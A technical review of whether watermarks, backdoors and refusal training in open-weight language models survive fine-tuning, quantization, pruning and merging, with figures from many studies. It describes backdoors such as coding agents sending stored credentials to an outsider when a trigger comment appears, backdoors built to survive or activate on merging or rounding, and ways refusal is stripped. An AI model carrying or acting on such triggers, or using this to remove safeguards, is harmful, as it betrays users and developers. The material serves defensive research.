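# The Persistence of Watermarks, Backdoors and Safety Training When a Model's Weights Are Changed

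## Three properties written into weights, and how their survival is measured

A large language model produces text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most of this is general knowledge and skill, but people also write specific properties into the weights on purpose. A text watermark is a statistical mark in the model's writing, a backdoor is a hidden reaction to a secret phrase, and safety training makes the model tend to refuse dangerous requests. These properties are stored in the same numbers as everything else in the model, so a later change to those numbers can weaken them, whether or not anyone intends it.

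The problem arises mainly with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and alter. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) cites the almost 200,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face as evidence that users commonly pass on edited versions. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40,000 models there are merges of other models. Developers cannot recall these copies, so a watermark or safeguard in an open-weight model is useful only to the extent that it persists. Persistence here means how much of a property remains after a stated modification. It also makes a backdoor more dangerous. Watermark researchers call persistence durability and distinguish it from robustness, which concerns edits to the text rather than to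 the weights.

### How people change weights

Training expresses the model's error on some examples as a single number, the loss, and then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This is gradient descent. One step of it is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient (the slope of the loss in each weight) and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The rule responds only to the examples at hand. Nothing in it protects what the model learned earlier.

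Pretraining applies gradient descent to a very large body of text, and fine-tuning continues it on a smaller set chosen for some purpose. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small correction. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 correction is the product of two thin matrices that together hold 131,072 numbers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

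Users also change weights without training. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, pruning sets some weights to zero, and merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them.

### A green list, a switch to German and a refusal

Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, describe a widely used text watermark known as KGW. At each step a secret key and the preceding tokens split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list. The scheme adds a small bonus to the model's score for every green token, so green tokens appear somewhat more often than chance would allow. Someone with the key counts the green tokens G in a text of n tokens and computes

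z = (G − γn) / √(γ(1 − γ)n)

When γ is one quarter, an ordinary text of 200 tokens contains about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6. A text with 70 green tokens has a z of 3.3, and roughly one ordinary text in two thousand would score that high by chance. Whoever runs the detector picks a cut-off for z, which sets the false positive rate (FPR), the share of ordinary texts wrongly flagged. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of watermarked texts that the detector catches at that cut-off.

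The software that runs the model usually adds the green bonus, so a user who has the weights can leave it out. To watermark an open-weight model, a developer has to put the bias into the weights. The most common method is distillation, which trains the model to match the next-token probabilities of a watermarked teacher until it favours green tokens without the bonus.

An owner uses a fingerprint to check whether a model running behind somebody else's service is theirs or descends from theirs, whereas a text watermark is evidence about a text. Some fingerprints consist of a secret query to which the model gives a fixed, unusual answer. Others restrict a watermark to one kind of input, such as French, and pool the evidence from many replies. As Hwang and colleagues point out, pooling lets an owner work with a much fainter signal. In the formula above, the score rises with the number of tokens.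 Suppose later training cuts the share of green tokens from 35 to 30 per cent, when chance alone would give 25 per cent. A single text of 200 tokens then scores about 1.6 on average, below a cut-off of 2.3 (an FPR of about 1%), but 800 tokens pooled from several replies score 3.3. The watermark can therefore still serve as a fingerprint after it has become too weak to detect reliably in single texts of that length.

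The literature does not use these terms consistently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, found that one mechanism, a trigger with a set response, was called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another. Their survey uses "fingerprint" only for traits that a model has without anyone's intervention, which is narrower than the sense most work on persistence needs. Watermarks and fingerprints also overlap. According to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a watermark learned into the weights can also serve as a fingerprint, but one that software adds during or after generation cannot.

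Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, gave a harmless backdoor to a model with 6.9 billion weights. The model wrote English as usual until a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt, then switched to German. More dangerous backdoors have the same structure. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied coding agents that send stored credentials to an outsider when a certain comment appears in the code they read. The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the target behaviour. Zhan and colleagues pair it with the false triggering rate, the same share on inputs without the trigger. A model that switched to German at random would have a high ASR and no real backdoor, but its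 false triggering rate would also be high.

Safety training is the most familiar of the three properties. It leads a model to decline when, for example, a user asks for help with a weapon. No secret input controls this behaviour. On that basis, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a triggered backdoor, which an explicit condition in the input switches on, from what it calls safety alignment drift, a change in the model's conduct across a broad range of requests. To measure the drift, researchers give the model harmful requests and grade its replies. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) relies on the StrongREJECT grader, which scores each reply between 0 and 1 according to how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. A low score means that the safety training has survived.

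| | Text watermark | Backdoor | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who embeds it | The model's developer | An attacker who supplies training data or a finished model | The model's developer |
| Who may want it gone | Users who want untraceable text | Developers and users who inherit the model | People seeking harmful help |
| Who can test for it | Holders of the secret key | Those who know the trigger | Anyone with a list of harmful requests |
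| What number counts as survival | TPR at a fixed FPR | ASR | A low harmfulness score |

The third row matters in practice because a person stripping refusal from a model can check progress after every step, while a developer trying to clean an inherited model usually does not know the trigger and so cannot check progress this way. The roles can also overlap, since a secret trigger can serve as an owner's fingerprint, an attacker's backdoor or a lock on a safeguard.

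### Incidental and deliberate modification

Someone who fine-tunes a watermarked model on medical notes may destroy the watermark without knowing it existed. This is an incidental modification, a change made for another purpose. A deliberate modification is made to remove the property. Similar pairs of terms appear throughout the literature. Liu and colleagues separate benign from adversarial transformations, and Hossain and colleagues separate accidental from malicious tampering.

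Ordinary use and a deliberate attack can involve the same operation. Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, as an example of what ordinary users do. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, used the same collection to simulate an adversary removing the watermark. A deliberate attack differs in that the adversary can try many settings and keep whichever does the most damage, so a fair test has to do the same. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of attack and model and recorded the most harmful result.

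They also required the altered model to keep at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, the search can find models that comply with every request but are no longer useful. For example, one version of Qwen3-8B reached its highest harmfulness score after its MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%. Work on watermarks and backdoors needs the same check, because losing one of these properties doesn't matter to the model's owner if the model becomes useless too.

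Published figures depend heavily on how hard the tester searches. Papers proposing safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but independent teams have found that the best of these safeguards hold for only several hundred training steps, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). A step usually processes several examples at once, so the gap is somewhat narrower than it looks. Still, a claim about persistence means little unless the reader knows who modified the weights and how hard they tried.

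### Retention and exclusion

Watermarks, backdoors and refusals are behaviours that a model has and might forget, so for them persistence means retention. For safety, developers also want some models to lack certain skills altogether, such as detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Persistence then means exclusion, where the model continues to lack the skill, and it fails if the model learns it.

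Refusing to use a skill is easy to confuse with lacking it, because both make a model unhelpful to someone planning harm. But a model trained to refuse still has the skill. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives this as the reason why a small fine-tuning run, or a single edit to the weights, is enough to undo refusal training. An attacker has to teach the skill to a model that lacks it.

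*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared suppressing a model's knowledge with keeping that knowledge out of its training data. The team pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights on data from which they had filtered text about dual-use biology. They also took a model trained on the unfiltered data and applied circuit breaking, a later round of training that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. When they fine-tuned both kinds of model on unrelated Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the suppressed knowledge returned. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge, because unrelated training can disrupt suppression but cannot teach facts that the training text does not contain. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning directly on the filtered subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten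 times as long as the safeguards that the team had added after pretraining.

Exclusion needs its own measures. O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice biology questions with four options. Guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They removed questions that models could answer from the options alone and added a second format that does not show the options together. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how many tokens of medical text a model must train on before it predicts such text as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered data. When they also suppressed the knowledge during pretraining, a model with a billion weights needed over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone.

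### One notation for all three

Let θ₀ be the weights at release and M a modification, so that M(θ₀) is the altered model. When the modification is training, θₜ denotes the weights after t steps. Let Lₚ(θ) be the property loss, which is low when the model shows the embedded property and rises as the property fades. For a distilled watermark, it is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities and those of the watermarked teacher. For a backdoor, it is the negative log-probability of the target output on triggered inputs. For refusal, it is the negative log-probability of a refusal in reply to harmful requests. The backdoor literature already uses this kind of loss. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) defines a backdoor loss alongside the loss on the user's own task and examines how the first changes as fine-tuning lowers the second.

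Researchers seldom publish Lₚ. They publish a score, such as a TPR or an ASR, and the score after t steps gives a survival curve S(t). For harmfulness, where low is good, S(t) can be one minus the score. The number of steps until a threshold c is crossed is then

T(c) = the smallest t for which S(t) < c

For exclusion, T is the number of steps before the missing skill appears.

Gloaguen and colleagues distilled KGW into Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned it on OpenWebText and tested 100 texts of 200 tokens at each point. At an FPR of 5%, the TPR was 0.99 before fine-tuning, 0.35 after 500 steps of full fine-tuning and 0.22 after 2,500. With LoRA on the same data, it was 0.76 after 500 steps and 0.52 after 2,500. T(0.5) is therefore below 500 steps for full fine-tuning and above 2,500 for LoRA, so T has to be reported with the training method, the data and the learning rate. The number of tokens per step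 matters too. Bakshi and colleagues' 2,500 steps covered about 60 million tokens, or about 24,000 per step.

T also reduces a curve to one number, which does not always work. Zhan and colleagues saw the ASR of their backdoors fluctuate during fine-tuning, so a single curve can cross a threshold more than once. Souly and colleagues embedded the switch to German in three ways, all with an ASR near 100% at the start, then continued training each model on clean text. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so which of them is more persistent depends on when they are measured. Three runs are too few to explain the difference, as the team acknowledges, but they do show that a ranking by T can reverse.

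*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Different sets of weights can compute exactly the same outputs but have different gradients, which determine how fast training changes a model. The paper rescaled the weights of one of the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* in this way. Within 293 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the model was almost level with its unfiltered counterpart, at 69.3% against 68.9% training accuracy. The paper concludes that filtering may contribute little or no resistance of its own. Whether or not that holds for other models and training methods, T evidently depends on how the weights store a model's knowledge as well as on what the model knows.

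### Shared mechanisms, shared limits, and what the scores allow

Two embedded properties share a mechanism if the same feature of the weights or of the modification explains why Lₚ rises for both. They share a limit if the same bound on what any embedding can withstand applies to both. Properties can share either one without the other. *Selective Capability Removal* notes that an attacker with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch, so no change to the weights makes a dangerous skill impossible to recover. The new model would also lack the watermark and the backdoor, so this limit applies to all three properties, but it doesn't explain why fine-tuning weakens any of them. A refusal and a backdoor could fade by the same process and still set different limits on removal, because someone removing refusals can check whether they are gone, while someone removing a backdoor without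 knowing its trigger cannot.

Published scores for the three properties cannot be compared directly, because the same number means something different for each. An ASR of 20% is alarming for a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues stress that even rare activations can do harm when an attacker has repeated chances, and five independent attempts at 20% have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. A TPR of 20% on single texts means that a watermark is no longer useful, since the detector would flag 5% of texts even if they had no watermark. A harmfulness score of 20% could come from a model with good safeguards or from one too weak to follow instructions. Hossain and colleagues found a score of 0.31 for the untouched base version of Mistral 7B and 0.64 for the version trained to follow instructions, and they attribute the lower score mainly to the base model's poor grasp of what it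 was asked.

An ASR of zero is ambiguous too. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a second backdoor into models that already had one and checked what happened to the first. In 19 of 115 experiments, the old trigger still worked but now set off the new backdoor's action. Measured by the ASR for the original action, the first backdoor was lost, although the model still responded to its trigger.

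We can compare the shape of the decline across the three properties and the conditions that alter it: whether most of the loss comes in the first few hundred steps, whether LoRA does less damage than full fine-tuning, and whether related data do more damage than unrelated data. The choice of test inputs also affects the results, as studies of watermarks and backdoors show. Bakshi and colleagues trained a model with a distilled watermark to follow instructions and then measured the TPR at an FPR of 1%. It was 0.95 on news text and 0.09 on answers to instructions, with wide variation between runs. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored coding agent on clean tasks and found an ASR of 20% when the trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's work, but 2% when it appeared at the first possible point.

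## Quantization, pruning and merging: changes that need no further training

Many people who download an open-weight model shrink it to fit on a laptop or combine it with another model, often with a single command and without training it on any new text. Any effect on a watermark, a backdoor or a refusal therefore comes only from the direct change to the weights.

### What each operation tries to keep

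Quantization to 4 bits limits each weight to sixteen possible values. A group of weights, often 64, shares a scale that sets the spacing between those values. The difference between the rounded weights and the originals is the rounding error, E. Simple methods round every weight to the nearest value. Others, such as GPTQ and AWQ, run the model on sample text (the calibration data) and choose the rounded values so that the model's internal signals change as little as possible.

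Pruning methods such as Wanda and SparseGPT also use calibration data, in their case to identify weights that can be set to zero with little effect on the model's activations. Quantization and pruning are therefore both meant to produce a smaller copy of the same model.

Merging aims at a new model with the strengths of its parents, so it does not try to preserve any one parent. The simplest merge is a weighted average,

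M(θ₀) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθ_b

where θ₀ stands for the released weights, θ_b for the other model's weights and t for the other model's share. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. Another family of methods works with task vectors, the differences between fine-tuned models and their common base. One of these, TIES, discards the smallest changes in each task vector and settles conflicts of sign before it combines them.

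### Watermarks survive compression and fade in a merge

Gloaguen and colleagues applied all three operations to watermarked versions of Llama 2 7B and measured the true positive rate (TPR) at a false positive rate of 5%. The TPR of their distilled KGW watermark was 0.99 before any change, 0.98 or 0.99 under three 4-bit methods, and between 0.98 and 1.00 after pruning removed half the weights. GaussMark, which adds random noise to one of the model's weight matrices, kept a TPR of at least 0.95 at 4 bits and 0.91 after the same pruning. The team did not quantize below 4 bits or prune more than half the weights, because the text then became too poor to use.

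Merging with the unwatermarked base did far more damage. The TPR of the distilled watermark fell to 0.50 when the two were mixed equally and to 0.04, no better than chance, when the base made up 90% of the merge.

For one watermark in the same experiment, Unremovable, the loss can be worked out on paper. It adds a fixed random number to the model's score for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with high numbers then turn up slightly too often, and a detector that knows the numbers looks for this excess. The numbers sit in an extra layer that the base model does not have. (Despite its name, the scheme is easy to defeat, since a user can switch the layer off.) SLERP computes

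M(θ₀) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₀ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ_b

where Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights. For the extra layer, the base contributes only zeros, which have no direction, and Gloaguen and colleagues set Ω to a right angle, π/2, in such cases. The θ_b term vanishes, sin Ω equals 1, and the noise ε shrinks to

sin((1 − t)π/2) ε

At t = 0.5 this is sin 45°, or 0.71 of the original noise. At t = 0.9 it is sin 9°, or 0.16. The measured TPRs were 0.93 and 0.35, so detection fell more slowly than the noise.

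The detector's cut-off explains most of this. Suppose that unmerged texts score 5 on average with a standard deviation of 1, that the score shrinks in proportion to the noise, and that the detector flags anything above 1.64. An even merge lowers the average to 3.5, and the detector still flags about 97% of texts. When the base model makes up 90% of the merge, the average falls to 0.8 and the detector flags about a fifth. If the scores of real texts vary more than this, both predictions move closer to the measured values.

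A distilled watermark consists of small changes spread through weights that the base model also has, with no separate layer, so the angle Ω between the two models' weights is close to zero. SLERP is then nearly a plain weighted average, which leaves a fraction 1 − t of the difference between the models.

| Share of the base (t) | Added noise left | TPR, added noise | Distilled difference left | TPR, distilled KGW |
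|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.7 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Some of the noise watermark's advantage therefore comes from the formula, which leaves a larger share of it in place at every value of t. But it still has an advantage when the amounts left are similar. The TPR was 0.83 with 0.45 of the noise left, and 0.50 with half of the distilled difference left. A distilled watermark presumably depends on changes in many layers working together, so half of each change may produce much less than half of the bias towards green tokens.

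The same notation helps explain why compression does so little harm to the watermark. A compressed model has the weights θ₀ + E, and a merged one has θ₀ − t(θ₀ − θ_b). Merging moves every weight straight back toward the base model, while rounding moves some weights up and others down, with no particular tendency to undo the watermark. In a model with 7 billion weights, the component of a random change along any single direction chosen in advance is typically only about 1/80,000 of the change's total length. Gloaguen and colleagues stress that methods using calibration data give further protection because they are designed to preserve the model's behavior, which includes the watermark.

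If this account is right, the damage from a merge should depend on the partner and the method. Experiments by Scharff and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B support this. At a false positive rate of 1%, an even merge with the unwatermarked model cut the true positive rate of two other distilled watermarks from nearly 90% to about 7% and 2%, and that of GaussMark from 89% to 34%. After a TIES merge, however, a distilled KGW watermark still had a true positive rate of 80% on English text. Scharff and colleagues attribute this to TIES keeping the dominant values from each parent instead of averaging them.

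The choice of merge partner matters just as much. When both parents descended from the watermarked model, one fine-tuned on mathematics and the other on German, each had a TPR of about 35% on English text, and their even average had 33%. Fine-tuning had already weakened the watermark, and merging weakened it almost no further. Ordinary users mostly merge models of this kind, so merging with the unwatermarked base is a harsher test than most watermarks will face unless someone is trying to remove them. Scharff and colleagues also used merging with the base to train more durable watermarks. A developer can prevent this merge by never publishing the unwatermarked weights. Bakshi and colleagues require this for OpenStamp, whose watermark is a fixed offset added to the final layer, because anyone with both versions could recover the offset by subtraction.

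### Backdoors: a partial cure

Researchers have studied the same operations as possible defences against backdoors. *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark from 2024, includes 4-bit quantization and 50% pruning among its seven defences. But compression is an unreliable defence. In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), the ASR stayed above 90% in every configuration, and 8-bit rounding left it at its original level of over 99%. The one detection method that had worked at full precision failed after the same rounding. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) also found that an ordinary backdoor in image classifiers kept an ASR close to 100% at all precisions.

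Results for language models are less uniform. In experiments for *CROW* (2024), a backdoor in Llama 2 13B still worked on 58% of triggered inputs after pruning and on 31% after quantization, but neither operation did much to lower the 73% ASR of a backdoor in CodeLlama 13B. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) examined backdoors that AI agents had written directly into the weights of vision-language models, which take images as well as text. One of them had an ASR of 96% at 4 bits but no longer activated at 8 bits, even though 8-bit rounding is finer. Several other models stopped working even on clean inputs after rounding. Their unedited versions still worked after the same rounding, so the edits had made the weights more sensitive to it.

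A compression method's effect on a backdoor also depends on what the method tries to preserve. *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (2024) tested compressing only the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, a technique for storing many fine-tuned versions in less space. On Llama 2 7B, this reduced one backdoor's attack success rate from 60% to 15%. The technique keeps the base exactly and approximates only what fine-tuning added, including the backdoor.

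Merging dilutes backdoors much as it dilutes watermarks. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, put five different backdoors into BERT, a small language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The attack success rates began between 82% and 100%. Averaging each backdoored model with one clean model cut them to between 35% and 66%. Averaging all five with the clean model, which gave each backdoor a one-sixth share, cut them to between 4% and 48%. That is close to the minimum, because even a clean classifier mistakenly gives the attacker's preferred answer on some triggered inputs. In Llama 2 7B, the same six-way merge cut the success rates of the two simplest backdoors from nearly 100% to 7% and 3%.

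But merging models in equal shares does not weaken every backdoor equally. One backdoor kept an ASR of 99.5% when the clean model was trained on a different collection of reviews, against 59% when both models were trained on the same data. Backdoored models trained for nine epochs (passes through the data) kept an ASR of 67% when merged with a clean model trained for three. Longer training probably moves a model further from the common starting point, which gives it more influence on the average. In *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024), an ordinary merge of a clean and a backdoored model had an ASR of 83% with its accuracy on clean inputs intact.

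Several groups have tried to describe a backdoor as something added to the weights, like the noise in the watermark example. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) splits the task vector of a backdoored model into a clean part and a backdoor part, and merging passes the backdoor part on to the new model. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) builds a defence that subtracts such a part, but it covers only image classifiers, not language models. If this description is right, averaging weights may not be the best way to remove a backdoor. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) proves that, in a simplified network without non-linear steps, exchanging whole layers between two backdoored models disrupts the backdoors, on average, at least as much as averaging the weights does.

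The backdoors discussed so far were not designed with merging in mind, but attackers can plan for it. *BadMerging* (2024) described an early backdoor built to survive a merge, which existing defences failed to stop, and *Merge Hijacking* (2025) extended the threat to large language models. An attacker can also build a model that behaves safely until someone merges it, as *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) both show.

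### Refusal depends on the particular rounding error

Quantization affects safety training differently from watermarks. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format. Seven of the eleven 4-bit versions made with AWQ or GPTQ refused harmful requests 12 to 68 percentage points less often than the original, while a standard measure of text quality fell by less than two points or rose. Q4_K_M, another 4-bit format, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points in all six models.

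Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that 4-bit rounding changed safety behaviour in both directions. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 35% of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around refusal training), down from 45% before rounding. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. On a different test, which supplied the opening words of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5 3B went on to produce harmful content 24% of the time, up from 18%. A third model showed no significant change, and neither did any model at 8 bits.

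Kaya tested whether any error of that size would have had the same effect by building altered copies of the Llama and Qwen models. Six copies of each model contained random or shuffled errors as large as the real rounding error. These changed compliance by about one point or less on average, although individual copies of Llama moved by as much as 7 points in either direction. Other copies contained the real error at half or double strength, or with its sign reversed. In these copies, the effect grew almost in proportion to the error, and its estimated direction reversed with the sign. Even at half strength, the error made Llama 6 points less compliant, a change that a standard test of how well the model predicts text would probably have missed.

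Random errors largely cancel, as the argument about watermarks assumed, but rounding a real model produces one particular error, which may lie in a direction that affects refusal. This would also explain why audits disagree. Kadadekar found that AWQ lowered Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate by 23 points, while Kaya's AWQ version of the same model showed no significant change. The two studies used different software and prompts, and each quantized version has its own rounding error. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) studied backdoors designed to appear only after rounding, in models of about a billion weights, and whether they appeared also depended on the quantization method.

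It is not settled why refusal is more vulnerable than a watermark. Calibration text may contain few harmful requests, so the method may do little to preserve the model's response to them, whereas a watermark is present in every kind of text. That cannot be the whole explanation, because many backdoors survive even though ordinary calibration text contains no triggers. How each property is measured probably matters more. A watermark detector adds up small biases over 200 tokens, so errors at single tokens average out. The first few tokens of a reply largely decide whether it is a refusal, and many replies in Kaya's tests were close to the boundary. Even 8-bit rounding changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, although roughly as many changed in one direction as in the other.

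### Merging with a less safe model

Chat models usually start as base models, which predict text but have had no safety training. Merging a chat model back towards its base is therefore the closest safety counterpart to the watermark experiment. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged the chat and base versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B in a range of proportions. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, fell as the base model's share grew, then levelled off near the base model's score. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%. Merging weakened a trained behaviour without adding knowledge, as expected if the base model already had as much knowledge as the chat model.

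The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base. Its measurements fit that claim, but the claim doesn't hold for merging in general, because a model's behaviour does not change in proportion to changes in its weights. For example, merging two safe models can produce an unsafe one.

Refusal survives merging when both parents have been through safety training. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested all ten pairwise merges of five fine-tuned models and found that compliance with plainly harmful requests stayed near zero. The watermark survived equally well when both parents carried it. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that use merging to restore safety lost in fine-tuning.

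### Is compression always the milder change?

Quantization to 4 bits and moderate pruning have little effect on watermarks, but merging with a model that lacks the watermark weakens them greatly. Backdoors mostly follow the same pattern, though quantization cut the Llama 2 13B backdoor to 31% and one merged model kept 83%. Refusal does not follow this pattern. The worst 4-bit versions lost most of their refusals, while merges between safety-trained models lost almost none.

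Merging has the more consistent explanation across the three literatures, because in each the result depends on whether the other model shares the property and on its share of the merge. The evidence is thinnest for safety training. The experiment that merged in increasing shares of the base model measured toxic language, but refusal rates at each share would be much more comparable with the watermark results. The backdoor figures for equal merges come mainly from small classifiers. None of these experiments merged a single model that had a watermark, a backdoor and safety training, so differences between the properties cannot be separated from differences between the models.

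## Further training: when new data disturb an old property

Compression and merging change a model's weights without training it on new text, but in fine-tuning the new text determines how the weights change. Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens watermarks, backdoors and safety training, even though its data contain no secret trigger or harmful requests and were not chosen to erase a watermark. A short calculation shows when to expect this.

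### One step of training, and a hundred

Let L_new be the loss on the new data, g_new its gradient at the released weights θ₀, and gₚ the gradient of the property loss at the same point. One step of gradient descent moves the weights by −ηg_new. For a small step, the property loss changes by approximately

Lₚ(θ₁) − Lₚ(θ₀) ≈ −η(gₚ · g_new) + ½η²(g_newᵀ H g_new)

The inner product gₚ · g_new multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and sums the results. It equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. A step that helps the new task also strengthens the property if the inner product is positive (the gradients are aligned), and weakens it if the inner product is negative (they are opposed). H is the Hessian of the property loss, so the last term is the effect of curvature. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used the first term to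 estimate how much training on one example lowers the loss on another.

Suppose that the learning rate is 0.01, that both gradients have length 1, and that neither changes over 100 steps. The property is a backdoor whose target output has a probability of 50% at the start, which is a property loss of 0.69. The first term alone gives these results:

| Gradients | Cosine | Change in loss per step | Change after 100 steps | Final probability of the target output |
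|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | −0.5 | +0.005 | +0.5 | 30% |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Aligned | 0.5 | −0.005 | −0.5 | 82% |

Real properties rarely start at 50%. A backdoor with an ASR near 100% usually has a low property loss already, so gₚ is short and aligned training has little left to improve. Curvature then matters more, and near a minimum it never lowers the loss. If the slope in the example rose by 1 for each unit of distance the weights moved, curvature would add 0.5 to the loss over the 100 steps and cancel the whole gain in the aligned case.

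The calculation also assumes plain gradient descent. Most fine-tuning software uses optimisers that rescale the step for each weight separately, so the weights move in a direction somewhat different from −g_new.

### When new data reach a property

A single layer shows what makes the inner product large or small. The layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. For one token, the gradient of the loss in W is δxᵀ, where δ is the slope of the loss in the layer's output. For two tokens, the inner product of their gradients splits into two factors:

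(x₁ · x₂)(δ₁ · δ₂)

The first factor measures how much the two inputs overlap inside the layer. The second measures whether the layer's output needs the same correction for both tokens. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to compare nearly a million training examples in about an hour.

New data therefore affect a property when they produce internal signals like those the property depends on. Whether they strengthen or weaken it depends on the correction that training makes. On this account, ordinary text should easily affect a text watermark, which influences almost every token the model writes. It should affect a backdoor less, because it doesn't contain the trigger. The effect on refusal should fall in between, since harmful requests have much the same form as harmless ones.

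### Backdoors and the gradient of the ordinary task

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* tested whether backdoors survive further training in a model with half a billion weights that judged whether film reviews were positive. When a trigger appeared, the model gave a stock apology instead. One version had a trigger made of rare tokens. For another, the team selected a trigger that made the backdoor's gradient resemble the gradient of the ordinary task. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.20 for the rare-token trigger and 0.60 for the selected one. Both backdoors initially had an attack success rate of 100%. After fine-tuning on clean reviews, the rate fell to 70% for the rare-token trigger and stayed at 100% for the selected one.

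The paper attributes the fall to a conflict between the two gradients. But a similarity of 0.20 is already positive, so the first-order term alone would predict no loss at all. Curvature may account for part of the discrepancy. The paper derives a bound that, in the notation used here, is

Lₚ(θ₀ + Δθ) ≤ Lₚ(θ₀) + (β/2)d² − υGd cos φ

where Δθ is the change in the weights, d its length, cos φ the gradient similarity, and β, υ and G positive constants. The bound rules out a loss only while d is below 2υG cos φ/β. With the same constants, a similarity of 0.60 lets the weights move three times as far as a similarity of 0.20 before the guarantee lapses. Even perfectly aligned gradients protect the backdoor only up to some distance, although the paper states no such limit for that case.

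How the team measured similarity may also matter. They compared gradients at the token embeddings that the final layer produces, rather than at the weights, because gradients over billions of weights are hard to compare. This roughly captures the second factor in the product above but leaves out the overlap of inputs. A similarity of 0.20 at the embeddings could therefore occur even when the inner product at the weights is near zero or negative.

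Two triggers are also too few to establish a trend, and they differ in more than gradient similarity. A third trigger is a useful control, because the team tuned it only to make the backdoor easy to learn, ignoring the ordinary task. It began at 100% in three models, but fine-tuning on clean reviews reduced it to 91% in the smallest, 77% in Llama 3.2 1B and 4% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the aligned trigger stayed at 100% in all three. Tuning a trigger to be easy to learn is evidently not enough to make the backdoor persist.

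The team then fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-1.5B model on mathematics and Python. The data contained neither film reviews nor the trigger, yet the ASR of the aligned backdoor fell to 67%, and accuracy on clean reviews fell to 81%. When the team mixed clean reviews back in, the ASR was 100% and the accuracy 88%. Training on clean reviews thus preserved the backdoor, as the first-order account predicts for aligned gradients. Freezing part of the model also kept the ASR at 100%, but accuracy on Python was then only 10%, compared with 46% without freezing.

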